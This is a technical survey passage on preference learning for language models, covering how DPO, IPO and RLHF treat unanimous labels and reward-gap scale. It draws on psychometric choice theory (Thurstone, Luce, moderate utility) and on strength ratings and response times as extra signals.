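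Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, improved DPO by adjusting its penalty separately for each pair. Their method estimates how the policy would change if β were slightly smaller or larger. If either change would separate the chosen and rejected responses more clearly, the method uses that value for the pair. The alternatives they tested included IPO, and the method beat most of them. It keeps DPO's loss, so unanimous pairs still have no finite optimum, and it can weaken the penalty on a pair that the model already separates well.

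These comparisons all use fairly small open models. The largest in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

### Mathematics, where a checker decides

In most preference data, a unanimous label might hide some disagreement, but preferences between solutions to math problems can be deterministic. A developer can sample several solutions to a problem, check the final answers automatically, and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. The correct solution will win every comparison, so the infinite reward gap is correct under the Bradley–Terry model.

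An infinite gap also seems less objectionable here, because a policy that follows it never gives the wrong solution, which is what the developer wants. The gap doesn't reflect how bad each mistake is, since a slip in the last line counts the same as complete nonsense, but this is a minor problem if only the final answer matters. The harm comes mainly from other changes that occur as the model makes the wrong solution less likely.

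In *Future Policy Aware Preference Learning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute the harm to text that correct and incorrect solutions share. Both may contain the same equations and intermediate steps, so making the incorrect solution less likely can also make useful steps less likely. The researchers found that the gradients for the two solutions point in similar directions, and that the incorrect solution's gradient is usually larger. Training adds the correct solution's gradient and subtracts the incorrect one's, so the incorrect solution can dominate the update.

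In DPO, this cannot happen to an opening passage that is identical in both solutions, because its contributions to the log-ratio gap cancel exactly. It can happen to shared text that comes after the solutions diverge. If one solution has an error in its second line and the same formula appears later in both, the formula follows different text in each, so its contributions no longer cancel.

DPO already trains less strongly on a pair as its reward gap grows, but Oh and colleagues argue that this reduction comes too late to protect the shared steps. Their method, FPA, predicts the future policy by extending the current policy's change from the reference policy, by 50% by default. It then uses the predicted policy to set how strongly to train on each pair.

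For one-token answers, FPA replaces DPO's weight σ(−Δ) with σ(−1.5Δ). At a gap of 4, the weight is 0.0025 instead of 0.018. This slows the growth of the gap but does not stop it. In the earlier single-pair model, the gap after a training time of 1,000 would be 4.9 instead of 6.9.

The table shows the average accuracy of three models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. The models were trained on pairs of solutions labelled by correctness. RPO adds a term to the DPO loss that makes the correct solution more likely. SimPER scores each solution by the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

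| Method | Accuracy without FPA | Accuracy with FPA |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.5% | – |
| DPO | 61.1% | 62.3% |
| RPO | 61.3% | 63.2% |
| SimPER | 61.9% | 64.5% |

The largest single gain was 5.75 percentage points, for SimPER with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. Plain DPO improved the average by more than 5 points, so it learned something useful despite the deterministic preferences. SimPER's scores always lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much the scores of two solutions can differ. This gave it only a small lead over DPO, and it still gained the most from FPA, so bounding the score does not seem to solve the problem of shared steps.

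A revised version of the paper makes the same point with a method that does not use the Bradley–Terry model. The method assigns fixed rewards to correct and incorrect solutions and weights each by its current probability. During long training runs, correct and incorrect solutions both became less likely, and accuracy fell sharply after about 14,000 steps. With FPA, accuracy stayed fairly stable. On Qwen3-4B, adding a KL penalty raised average accuracy from 46.3% to 48.4%, while FPA raised it to 51.8%.

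Oh and colleagues did not test IPO, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 53,000 pairs of mathematical solutions, and found that methods based on the difference between two responses, such as DPO and IPO, did at least as well as methods that score each response separately.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, compared DPO and IPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and chemistry. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 46.6% with DPO and 47.2% with IPO. On mathematics questions alone, accuracy after training was 29.0% with DPO and 29.3% with IPO. The overall difference between the two methods is within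 sampling error for a test of about 2,400 questions.

IPO did have a clear lead over DPO, 31.7% to 27.1%, when they trained the model on UltraFeedback instead and tested it on MMLU-Pro. IPO may therefore have helped the model to transfer what it learned. But both training sets have one label per pair, so the infinite gap alone doesn't explain why IPO helped much more with one than with the other. Smaller models gave mixed results at ranking held-out MMLU-Pro answers, with IPO doing better than DPO on Llama 3.2 1B and worse on Qwen3-0.6B.

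### Failures with finite gaps

Gopalan and colleagues' paper is mainly about a different problem, which can make DPO fail even with unlimited data and finite reward gaps. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot adjust the probability of each response independently. DPO then finds the compromise that best fits the recorded comparisons, so the result depends on which pairs people happened to compare most often.

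Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. People prefer B to A with probability 0.73, A to C with probability 0.73, and B to C with probability 0.88. The reference policy makes all three equally likely. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely relative to C also makes B less likely.

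Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO fits their true gap of 1 by setting θ = 1/β, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. RLHF with an accurate reward model takes B's reward into account and moves θ the other way. For β = 10, the resulting policies are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.97 |
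| RLHF | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 1.02 |

DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training, and more labels in the same proportions would not help. If most comparisons were between A and B instead, DPO would produce a policy close to the RLHF policy.

IPO would have the same problem. With the same comparisons, its target gap between A and C is 0.23, so θ is still positive and B still becomes less likely. The change is smaller at β = 10, but mostly because IPO's rewards are on a smaller scale.

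Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to DPO's implicit reward for each response in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to the part of the reward that should not affect the best policy, at least when the policy stays close to the reference. The numbers can then account for preferences that the policy cannot represent, so training no longer has to distort the policy to fit them.

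AuxDPO scored 52.0% on MMLU-Pro after training on the benchmark's own questions and 39.3% after training on UltraFeedback, well ahead of IPO both times. It does not keep the gap on a unanimous pair finite, and if anything, its extra numbers make it easier to fit every label. Making the policy's task more flexible helped more than giving the gap a finite target, at least in these experiments.

Some preferences are also impossible to fit. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this problem separately from limited model capacity and limited data. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the gap between their rewards, so the log-odds for a over c must equal the sum of those for a over b and b over c. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c, each with probability 0.8. All three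 log-odds are 1.39, but the first two imply that the third should be 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94.

With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting rewards predict probabilities of about 0.73, 0.73 and 0.87. All the gaps are finite and the ranking is correct, but the model underestimates two preferences and overestimates the third. More labels will not remove this kind of error, and Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove it either.

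## What a reward gap measures when choice noise is the unit

Even when the Bradley–Terry model predicts people's choices perfectly, its rewards do not show how much people care about the outcomes. Suppose a rater has a utility u(y) for each response, a number for how much the rater values it. On each reading, a random error makes the response look somewhat better or worse than that, and the rater picks whichever response looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probability is

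P(y over y′) = σ((u(y) − u(y′))/s),

where the noise scale s measures the spread of the errors. Comparing this with the Bradley–Terry formula gives

Δ = (u(y) − u(y′))/s.

Multiplying every utility and the noise by the same positive number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can separate the scale of the utilities from the scale of the noise. A rater with a utility difference of 1 and noise of 0.1 has a reward gap of 10, and so does a rater with a utility difference of 0.1 and noise of 0.01. Both pick the better response 99.995% of the time.

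If the noise is the same for every pair, the ratio between two reward gaps still equals the ratio between the utility differences. In principle, one could learn that lethal advice is a hundred times worse than a typo. But the size of a gap can be estimated only from how often people choose the worse response, and those choices become extremely rare as the noise falls. The table shows this for utility differences of 0.1 and 10.

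| Noise scale s | Gap for a difference of 0.1 | Worse response chosen | Gap for a difference of 10 | Worse response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 49.8% | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 47.5% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 27% | 100 | practically never |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.005% | 1,000 | practically never |

In the last row, people choose the worse response in the pair with the smaller difference about once in 22,000 comparisons. An ordinary data set would contain only unanimous labels for both pairs, so it wouldn't show that one difference is a hundred times the other. As s goes to zero, the gap for every strict preference grows to infinity and only the order of the responses remains, so comparisons by very careful raters are a poor way to measure how much better one response is than another.

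The noise also depends on how a developer collects the labels. If more careful raters have the same utilities but half the noise, every reward gap doubles. With β unchanged, the policy then moves further from the reference.

### Thurstone's unit of measurement

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), Thurstone deliberately made noise the unit of measurement. He argued that an impression of, say, the quality of someone's handwriting has no size of its own, so one impression cannot be twice another. But the same handwriting specimen looks better on some occasions than on others, and one can count how often it gives each impression. He proposed using the standard deviation of the impressions from one chosen specimen as the unit for the whole scale.

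This unit was meant to replace the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that people can detect. Thurstone objected that nobody had ever found such a minimum. People distinguish two stimuli more often as the difference between them grows, so a researcher has to choose the frequency, such as 75%, at which a difference counts as noticeable. In the Bradley–Terry model, 75% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10, so a gap of 10 is about nine just noticeable differences. It describes how easily people can tell that one answer is better than the other.

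Thurstone also saw that the unit might not be the same everywhere. Educational researchers at the time built scales for grading handwriting and drawings on the principle that differences people notice equally often are equal. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows how this can fail. Judges agree closely about specimen A but less about B and least about C, and the spread of their impressions grows by half from A to B and again from B to C. Suppose B is better than A by one standard deviation of A's impressions, and C is better than B by one standard deviation of B's.

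For independent impressions, Thurstone's law says that the proportion of judges who prefer B to A depends on

(b − a)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²),

where a and b are the average impressions and σ_A and σ_B their spreads. Taking σ_A as 1 gives 1/√(1 + 2.25), or 0.55, which corresponds to 71% of judges. The calculation for C and B has every quantity multiplied by 1.5, so the proportion is again 71%. A Bradley–Terry model would assign both pairs a reward gap of 0.90, although the second difference in quality is 1.5 times the first.

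Equal differences in quality can also produce different reward gaps. In Thurstone's second example, B and C are equally good and both are better than A, but judges disagree much more about C. Perhaps 90% or 95% of them would prefer B to A, while only 70% or 80% would prefer C to A. The corresponding reward gaps are 2.2 to 2.9 for B and 0.8 to 1.4 for C.

As with the assumption that impressions are normally distributed, Thurstone thought the assumption of equal noise was safe for lifted weights but "hardly likely" to hold for English compositions. He wanted researchers to check it each time. A language model's answers are much more like compositions than like weights.

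### How Luce handled certain choices

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula without assuming any hidden impressions. Under his choice axiom, the probability that a person chooses x from a full set of options equals the probability that their choice from the full set falls in a smaller group containing x, multiplied by the probability that they choose x when only that group is available. It follows that each option has a positive strength v and is chosen with probability proportional to its strength. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log v.

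This formula cannot produce probabilities of 0 or 1 from positive strengths. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* describes how Luce handled these cases. If people never choose x over some other option in the set, removing x does not change how they choose among the rest. The formula applies only to sets in which every pairwise choice is uncertain. When people always choose one option over another, Luce compared the strengths of the two by multiplying the odds along a chain of uncertain choices that connects them.

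In the earlier chain of upsets, two steps, each with odds of 9 to 1, gave a reward gap of 4.39. Luce's method assigns the same finite gap even if people always choose the first response over the last, because it calculates the gap from the steps alone. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people choose the first response only 98.8% of the time. The method cannot assign a gap if no such chain exists, but one of Luce's axioms assumes that there is always a chain.

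Some critics called this treatment "distinctly artificial". Horan defends it in *Threshold Luce Rules* by showing that Luce's axioms describe a person who chooses in two stages, both based on the same strengths. The person first discards any option that is clearly worse than another, then chooses among the rest according to Luce's formula. This combines Luce's 1959 theory with his 1956 theory, which started research on just noticeable differences in economics. In a simple version, the person discards every option whose reward is more than some threshold below the best one. If the threshold is 3, the person always picks the better of two responses, whether the gap is 3.1 or 30. If the person always picks the same response, we therefore learn only that the gap exceeds the threshold.

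Horan notes two possible reasons an option is never chosen. The sample may be too small to include the rare occasions when the option looks best, as Luce pointed out. Or people may see that the option is worse in every respect. Luce's examples of the second kind are a gamble that is less likely to win the same prize and a bundle that contains less of every good. People can be certain about such choices however small the difference is, even if one bundle has only one apple fewer than the other.

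### The typo and a third answer

The misspelt answer is a similar case. Let y be the correctly spelt version, y′ the version with "goverment", and z a shorter, less formal answer to the same question. Suppose people choose y over z 70% of the time. A typo rarely decides a comparison between texts this different, so suppose they choose y′ over z 69% of the time.

The odds are 2.33 to 1 for y over z and 2.23 to 1 for y′ over z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of y over y′ are the ratio of these, 1.05 to 1, so people should choose y over y′ 51% of the time, but everyone chooses y. One of Luce's axioms also fails. It requires that if people always choose y over y′ and usually choose y′ over z, they always choose y over z, but they choose y over z only 70% of the time.

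A reward model has to fit these choices anyway. The table shows the best-fitting reward gaps when each response has its own reward and the pairs (y, z) and (y′, z) have 100 labels each.

| Labels on y and y′, all for y | y over z | y′ over z | y over y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 0.13 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.30 | −0.30 | 3.60 |

All the gaps are finite, because z sometimes beats y and sometimes loses to y′. But the unanimous labels distort the other estimates. With 100 of them, the model predicts that 53% of people prefer the misspelt answer to z, when 69% do. With 1,000, it ranks the misspelt answer below z. The misspelling changes only one choice in a hundred when people compare the answer with z, but it has this large effect on the estimates because people notice it so reliably when the two versions are side by side.

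Utilities can explain all three choices if the noise depends on the pair. The two versions of the answer differ only by a typo, so anything else that might sway a rater affects both equally. Comparing either version with z means weighing length against detail and tone against precision, and people weigh these differently. If the noise scale is 1 for comparisons with z, the typo lowers the answer's utility by about 0.05. For 98% of people to choose y over y′, which allows for some who skim, the noise scale for that pair would have to be about 0.012, some 80 times smaller.

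### Similar options are easier to compare

Economists and psychologists have known examples like this since the 1950s. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who in 1958 described a consumer equally likely to choose either of two very different bundles of goods. A small addition to the first bundle makes the consumer certain to choose it over its original version, but should not make the consumer certain to choose it over the other bundle.

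The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then shown a second bicycle, the same as the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between a bicycle and the pony, but immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the one without. In a later version by the psychologist Amos Tversky, the options are a trip to Rome, a trip to Paris, and the same trip to Paris with a small cash bonus. Everyone would prefer the Paris trip with the bonus to the one without, but few people torn between the two cities would choose Paris because of the bonus.

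Experiments support this. In 1969, Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. Inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the smaller one had a similar shape and 67% of the time when it had a different shape. This evidence is unusually clean because the researchers could measure the difference in area, which was the same in both comparisons.

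Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) found the same pattern with gambles. For each of 21 students, they adjusted a low-risk and a high-risk lottery until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then introduced other lotteries, including one that was better than the low-risk lottery in every respect and one that was worse in every respect. Since the low-risk and high-risk lotteries were equally attractive, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a student would choose a given new lottery over either of them equally often.

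| Choice | Against the similar option | Against the dissimilar option | Implied reward gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle | 85% | 67% | 1.73 and 0.71 |
| Over the low-risk or high-risk lottery, choosing the improved one | 95% | 78% | 2.94 and 1.27 |
| Over the worsened lottery, choosing the low-risk or high-risk one | 96% | 67% | 3.18 and 0.71 |

The reward gap is 2.3 to 4.5 times as large when the options are similar. None of these choices was certain, so the problem affects finite gaps too.

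He and Natenzon study a model that allows for it, which they call the moderate utility model:

P(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j))/d(i, j)).

Here F is an increasing function such as σ, and d(i, j) measures how different the two options are. This distance replaces the noise scale, so each pair has its own scale. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two options cannot exceed the distance by way of a third.

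The model can represent a set of choice probabilities if and only if they are moderately transitive, as He and Natenzon prove. This means that if people choose i over j and j over k more than half the time, the probability that they choose i over k must be greater than the smaller of those two probabilities, unless all three are equal. If the first two are 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the third must exceed 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it must be at least 0.8. The typo example meets the weaker condition, since 70% is more than 69%, but not the stricter one.

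Even with the extra freedom, the model can be wrong. With five options, it permits fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings of choice probabilities that would be possible if people only had to be consistent about which option wins each contest. The choices of female túngara frogs, which select mates by their calls, also fit the model. The frogs preferred call B to A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they would prefer B to C in 90%. They did so in 69%, which is just enough to satisfy moderate transitivity.

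In the typo example, the triangle inequality limits how much the typo can lower utility. The correct and misspelt answers are close together, so they must be almost equally far from z. If F is σ, 98% of people choose y over y′, and the distance from y′ to z is 1, the typo must lower utility by between 0.04 and 0.06. The Bradley–Terry gap for this pair alone would be 3.9.

### What unanimity can justify

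A defender of the Bradley–Terry scale could reply that noise often shrinks as the stakes grow. A rater who notices a lethal dose in one answer will probably reread both answers, whereas a rater choosing between two greetings may not bother. A large reward gap would then tend to indicate an important difference, though it would exaggerate how important. For example, if a utility difference of D comes with noise of 1/(1 + D), the reward gap is D(1 + D). Differences of 1 and 10 then produce gaps of 2 and 110, which keeps their order but increases the ratio between them from 10 to 55.

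But similarity between the two answers can also lower noise, and the labels don't show whether similarity or attention was the cause. Raters who work through hundreds of pairs also bear none of the consequences of a bad answer, so they have less reason than a patient would to slow down for a dangerous one.

Another argument for a common noise scale is that it predicts choices well. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1931), Thurstone analysed the answers of 250 Chicago high-school pupils who had said, for 78 pairs of nationalities, which they would rather associate with. A model with equal noise for all thirteen nationalities missed the observed proportions by 3.6 percentage points on average. Giving each nationality its own noise reduced this to 2.5 points, but some of that improvement was inevitable because the second model had more parameters to adjust. Equal noise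 may be good enough if the only goal is to predict choices.

However, an average error in percentage points is a poor measure of accuracy for large reward gaps. A prediction of 99.5% when the true figure is 96% is off by 3.5 points, about the average in Thurstone's study, but it implies a gap of 5.3 instead of 3.2.

He and Natenzon describe the ratio of utility difference to distance as the strength of a preference. That is a reasonable use of the word, since people firmly prefer correct spelling. Unanimity is also a strong reason to choose y over y′. If a developer must pick one of the two and nothing else depends on the choice, ten out of ten labels favoring y are enough to decide, and the size of the gap doesn't matter.

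The size of the gap matters when choosing y means giving up something else. Suppose raters compare answers about a medicine. When two answers differ only by a typo, 98% of people choose the one without it, which gives a gap of 3.9. When one answer adds a warning about a dangerous interaction with another drug, 90% prefer it, since some raters find the warning long-winded, and the gap is 2.2. A reward model that adds up these effects scores a correctly spelt answer without the warning 1.7 above a misspelt answer with it. The model therefore predicts that 84% of people would choose the answer without the warning, though probably very few would.

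The KL penalty involves a similar trade-off, because it subtracts β from the reward for each unit of divergence from the reference policy. Take the typo pair with equal reference probabilities and β = 1. With a reward gap of 3.9, the optimal policy gives the correct version a probability of 0.98, at a divergence of 0.60. If the typo lowers utility by only 0.05, in units of the noise in an ordinary comparison, this shift raises average utility by about 0.02. A policy based on that utility would give the correct version a probability of 0.51.

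The extra divergence may be harmless when the two texts are nearly identical. But a developer who wants to limit the total divergence then has to raise β for the whole model, which also holds back improvements people care about much more. IPO would limit the gap to half a unit, but its unit is the share of people who agree, which measures importance no better.

### Averaging across people

To find the best response for a group, one has to add up how much the choice matters to each member, but a reward gap divides each member's utility difference by their noise. Suppose one rater prefers y by a utility difference of 1 with noise of 0.1, and another prefers y′ by 0.2 with noise of 0.01. Their average utility favours y by 0.4, but their individual reward gaps are 10 and −20, which favour y′ by an average of 5. Standard RLHF pools their labels instead, and since the two raters nearly always disagree,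 the pooled gap is about zero. Neither calculation recovers the difference in average utility, even with unlimited labels.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the worst damage this can do with the ratio from their Borda bound, the best available average utility divided by the one achieved, which they call the distortion. The noise scale s is the same for everyone and equals 1 divided by the factor in that bound. They prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee, however many people take part, a distortion below

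(1/(2s)) · (1 + e^(−1/s))/(1 − e^(−1/s))

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for s = 1, 5 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 0.01.

The proof uses a population with two groups. With s = 0.1, the first group is 4.8% of people and has a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every other response. The remaining 95.2% have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for every other response. The first group chooses a almost every time, and the second, which is nearly indifferent, chooses it 47.5% of the time. Overall, a wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The labels therefore don't distinguish a from the other responses, although its average utility is five times that of any of them.

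The minority's preference is a hundred times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts the choice probability only twenty times as far from one half (by 50 percentage points instead of 2.5), because a probability cannot exceed 1. This limit reduces the strong preference's influence by a factor of five, which is exactly the distortion. As a result, a minority with strong preferences counts for too little when a developer pools its labels with everyone else's, even though a unanimous group's labels produce an infinite gap on their own.

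Asking each person for more comparisons would not help the usual methods. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit would still apply to every method, including RLHF, that avoids favouring a response that loses to each of the others by a majority. Nash learning, the game between two language models described earlier, achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF and DPO do worse, with a worst case of at least about 1/s, twice the minimum, when s is small and there is no limit on divergence from the reference policy.

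With a limit on the divergence, the worst case for RLHF and DPO grows exponentially in 1/s. Here is an example based on the construction in the proof. Suppose s = 0.1 and 99.97% of people have utilities of 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. The remaining 0.03% have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, which beats a and b almost every time. But b wins 0.035% of its comparisons with c because of its few supporters, while a wins only 0.027%, so b gets a higher fitted reward than a.

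This would be harmless if the policy could choose c. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and splits its probability between a and b, and the limit on divergence lets the trained policy shift probability freely, but only between a and b. RLHF then puts nearly all the probability on b, with an average utility of 0.0003. Response a would have given 0.1, over 300 times as much.

All the reward gaps in this example are finite, since every response sometimes beats every other. But the example is contrived and depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. The worst case they have established under that condition grows in proportion to 1/s.

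They also point out that deterministic choices don't show how strongly a person prefers one option, since someone who always picks y may care a great deal or may just be breaking a tie. Their guarantees therefore depend on noise. They note that the Bradley–Terry model would recover a person's utilities up to a constant if one could ask that person to compare the same pair many times. This assumes that everyone has the same known noise scale. Without that assumption, the model could still assign a reward gap of 10 to both the rater with a utility difference of 1 and the rater with a difference of 0.1, even after repeated questions.

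## Data that could show how strong a unanimous preference is

If more labels on a unanimous pair also agree, they raise the lower bound on its reward gap Δ but don't give an upper bound. If each rater dissents with probability δ, n independent labels all favour y with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when δ is about 3/n, because log 0.05 is about −3. After n labels without a dissenter, we can therefore be 95% confident that δ is below about 3/n, so Δ is above roughly log(n/3).

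| Unanimous labels | Upper bound on the dissent rate | Lower bound on Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 12.7 |

Collecting ten times as many unanimous labels raises the lower bound on the reward gap by only about 2.3, and no number of them gives an upper bound. Showing that a gap is at least 10 would take about 66,000 labels, and someone would almost certainly misclick before then. The bound also depends only on the number of labels, so it is the same whether people are unanimously rejecting a typo or lethal advice. To learn how much people care, a developer has to ask them a different question or record something else about their choices.

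### Strength ratings

The simplest addition is to ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators usually rated each pair, choosing between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Their agreement on direction and strength was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers discarded outlying ratings and pairs without a clear overall preference.

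Developers have mostly used such ratings to adjust the Bradley–Terry loss. For Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a margin m from the gap, which gives −log σ(Δ − m). Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by m, so that stronger preferences count for more. Neither change makes the gap on a unanimous pair finite. In the earlier single-pair model at training time t = 1,000, pairs with m = 1 and m = 3 have gaps of 7.9 and 9.9 with the margin, and 6.9 and 8.0 with the multiplied loss. The ratings separate the two pairs a little, but most of each gap comes from the length of training.

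On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better response first, the models trained with the ordinary loss and with the margin both scored 91.5%, and the model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7%. The test checks only rankings, so these scores are little evidence of how large the gaps are. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, and no use of graded preferences has become standard.

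*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models the ratings directly. A rater's impression of the gap is Δ plus a random error, and thresholds divide the impressions into grades. If "slightly better" covers impressions between 1 and 3, ten ratings of "slightly better" give a best-fitting gap of 2. Moderate grades can therefore keep the fitted gap finite, which unanimous binary labels cannot do.

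However, they also estimate the thresholds from the data, which brings the infinite gap back. They prove that if some set of rewards and thresholds puts every training example in its correct grade, the solution is unbounded without regularisation, because multiplying all the gaps and thresholds by ten fits the ratings even better. Disagreement about grades can prevent this. If six raters say "slightly better" and four say "better", the gap lies about 0.4 below the threshold between those grades, provided the grades are wide. But the gap is then measured in units of the noise in people's grading, so unanimous grades can make it infinite, just as unanimous choices did.

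Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, bring ratings into DPO. Write R for the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. One of their methods, RDPO, adds the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective, which leads to the loss

−log σ(βh − (β/β₁)R),

where a smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the ratings. For a unanimous pair this only shifts the DPO loss curve, so their proof needs a separate limit on the gap. Another method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to the DPO loss:

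−log σ(βh) + (R − βh)²/(2V).

One method treats each rating gap R as a normally distributed measurement of the true reward gap, with variance V, which makes the optimal reward gap finite. With V = 1, a unanimous pair gets a reward gap of 1.23 if R is 1 and 3.05 if R is 3. These reward gaps are in rating points, and the method assumes that one rating point equals one unit of choice noise.

If the ratings are accurate, the number of comparisons that ML-RDPO needs for its guarantee grows polynomially with the largest possible reward. The number for DPO grows exponentially because large reward gaps produce almost no dissent to learn from. RDPO's guarantee is never worse than DPO's if β₁ is chosen to suit the accuracy of the ratings.

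In experiments with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons and came second or third in the others. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's results hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10 but worsened quickly at 1/40. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the pairs had no ratings. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, so these results show that extra scores help training but don't test whether people can reliably report the strength of their preferences.

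The evidence from human ratings is weaker. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give larger gaps to pairs with stronger signals of preference. On a data set with four annotators per pair, using the annotators' own strength ratings improved accuracy on the second version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the level of agreement among annotators improved it by 3.0 points. But annotators are unanimous about both the typo and the lethal advice, so the most useful signal in this experiment would be the same for both.

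### Response times

Developers can also record how long each choice takes. In the usual model, drift diffusion, a rater accumulates noisy evidence about which response is better. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a rate v, the utility difference, and the rater chooses when it reaches a threshold a in either direction. With a standard amount of noise, the probability of choosing the better response is σ(2av), which has the same form as in Bradley–Terry. The predicted mean decision time is (a/v) · tanh(av), where tanh is an S-shaped function that approaches 1 for large values.

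The table shows the predictions for a = 1, in the model's own units of time.

| Utility difference v | Reward gap | Chance of the worse response | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 20 | practically zero | 0.10 |

Ten raters would almost certainly be unanimous in both of the last two rows, but they would decide twice as fast in the last row. Their average decision time would typically be within 0.03 of 0.20 in the second-to-last row and within 0.01 of 0.10 in the last, so ten raters are enough to tell the two pairs apart.

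*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses decision times to estimate preferences. If each choice is scored as 1 for y and −1 for y′, the mean score divided by the mean decision time is v/a. Noisier evidence would not change this ratio, because it would bring the mean score closer to zero and shorten the mean decision time in the same proportion. The ratio therefore measures the preference in units of the rater's threshold instead of choice noise.

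Li and colleagues show why decision times help most when choices are nearly certain. The information in a choice depends on its variance, which shrinks exponentially as the preference gets stronger, while the mean decision time shrinks only in inverse proportion to the preference's strength. Their example is an online shop whose customers skip almost every product, so only the speed of skipping shows which products they dislike most. In simulations based on three data sets of real choices and decision times, a system searching for a person's favourite option within a time budget made fewer mistakes when it used both choices and times. For weak preferences, the times added little.

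In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extend the approach to neural reward models. For rewards linear in known features, they prove that estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are available, but polynomially when response times are added. Their experiments with real stimuli used images, which people take in much faster than long answers.

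These estimates rely on the drift-diffusion model. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) assume only that people choose faster when the utility difference they perceive at that moment is larger. Under this assumption, if most people choose y, and those who choose y′ are not much faster, then y has the higher average utility, whatever the distribution of the noise.

With symmetric noise, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can also compare the strength of two preferences that share a response. Suppose a share p of people choose z over x. The other 1 − p perceive a difference below zero, so by symmetry a share 1 − p perceive more than twice the average difference. This second group chooses z fastest and makes up (1 − p)/p of everyone who chooses it. The slowest person in the group perceives exactly twice the average difference, so a longer response time for that person means a weaker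 preference.

This measure is fragile for nearly unanimous pairs. If 98 of 100 people choose z, it depends on the second-fastest of their 98 response times, which could easily belong to someone who clicked without reading. If all 100 choose z, it depends on the fastest response.

Reading time also makes response times harder to interpret. A rater may need a minute to read two long answers and a second to choose, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people spend before deciding may depend on the text. Kaufmann and colleagues only compared times from the same annotator on texts of similar length, but the times still did not improve their reward model. They suspect the recorded times were too long because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and explain their choices.

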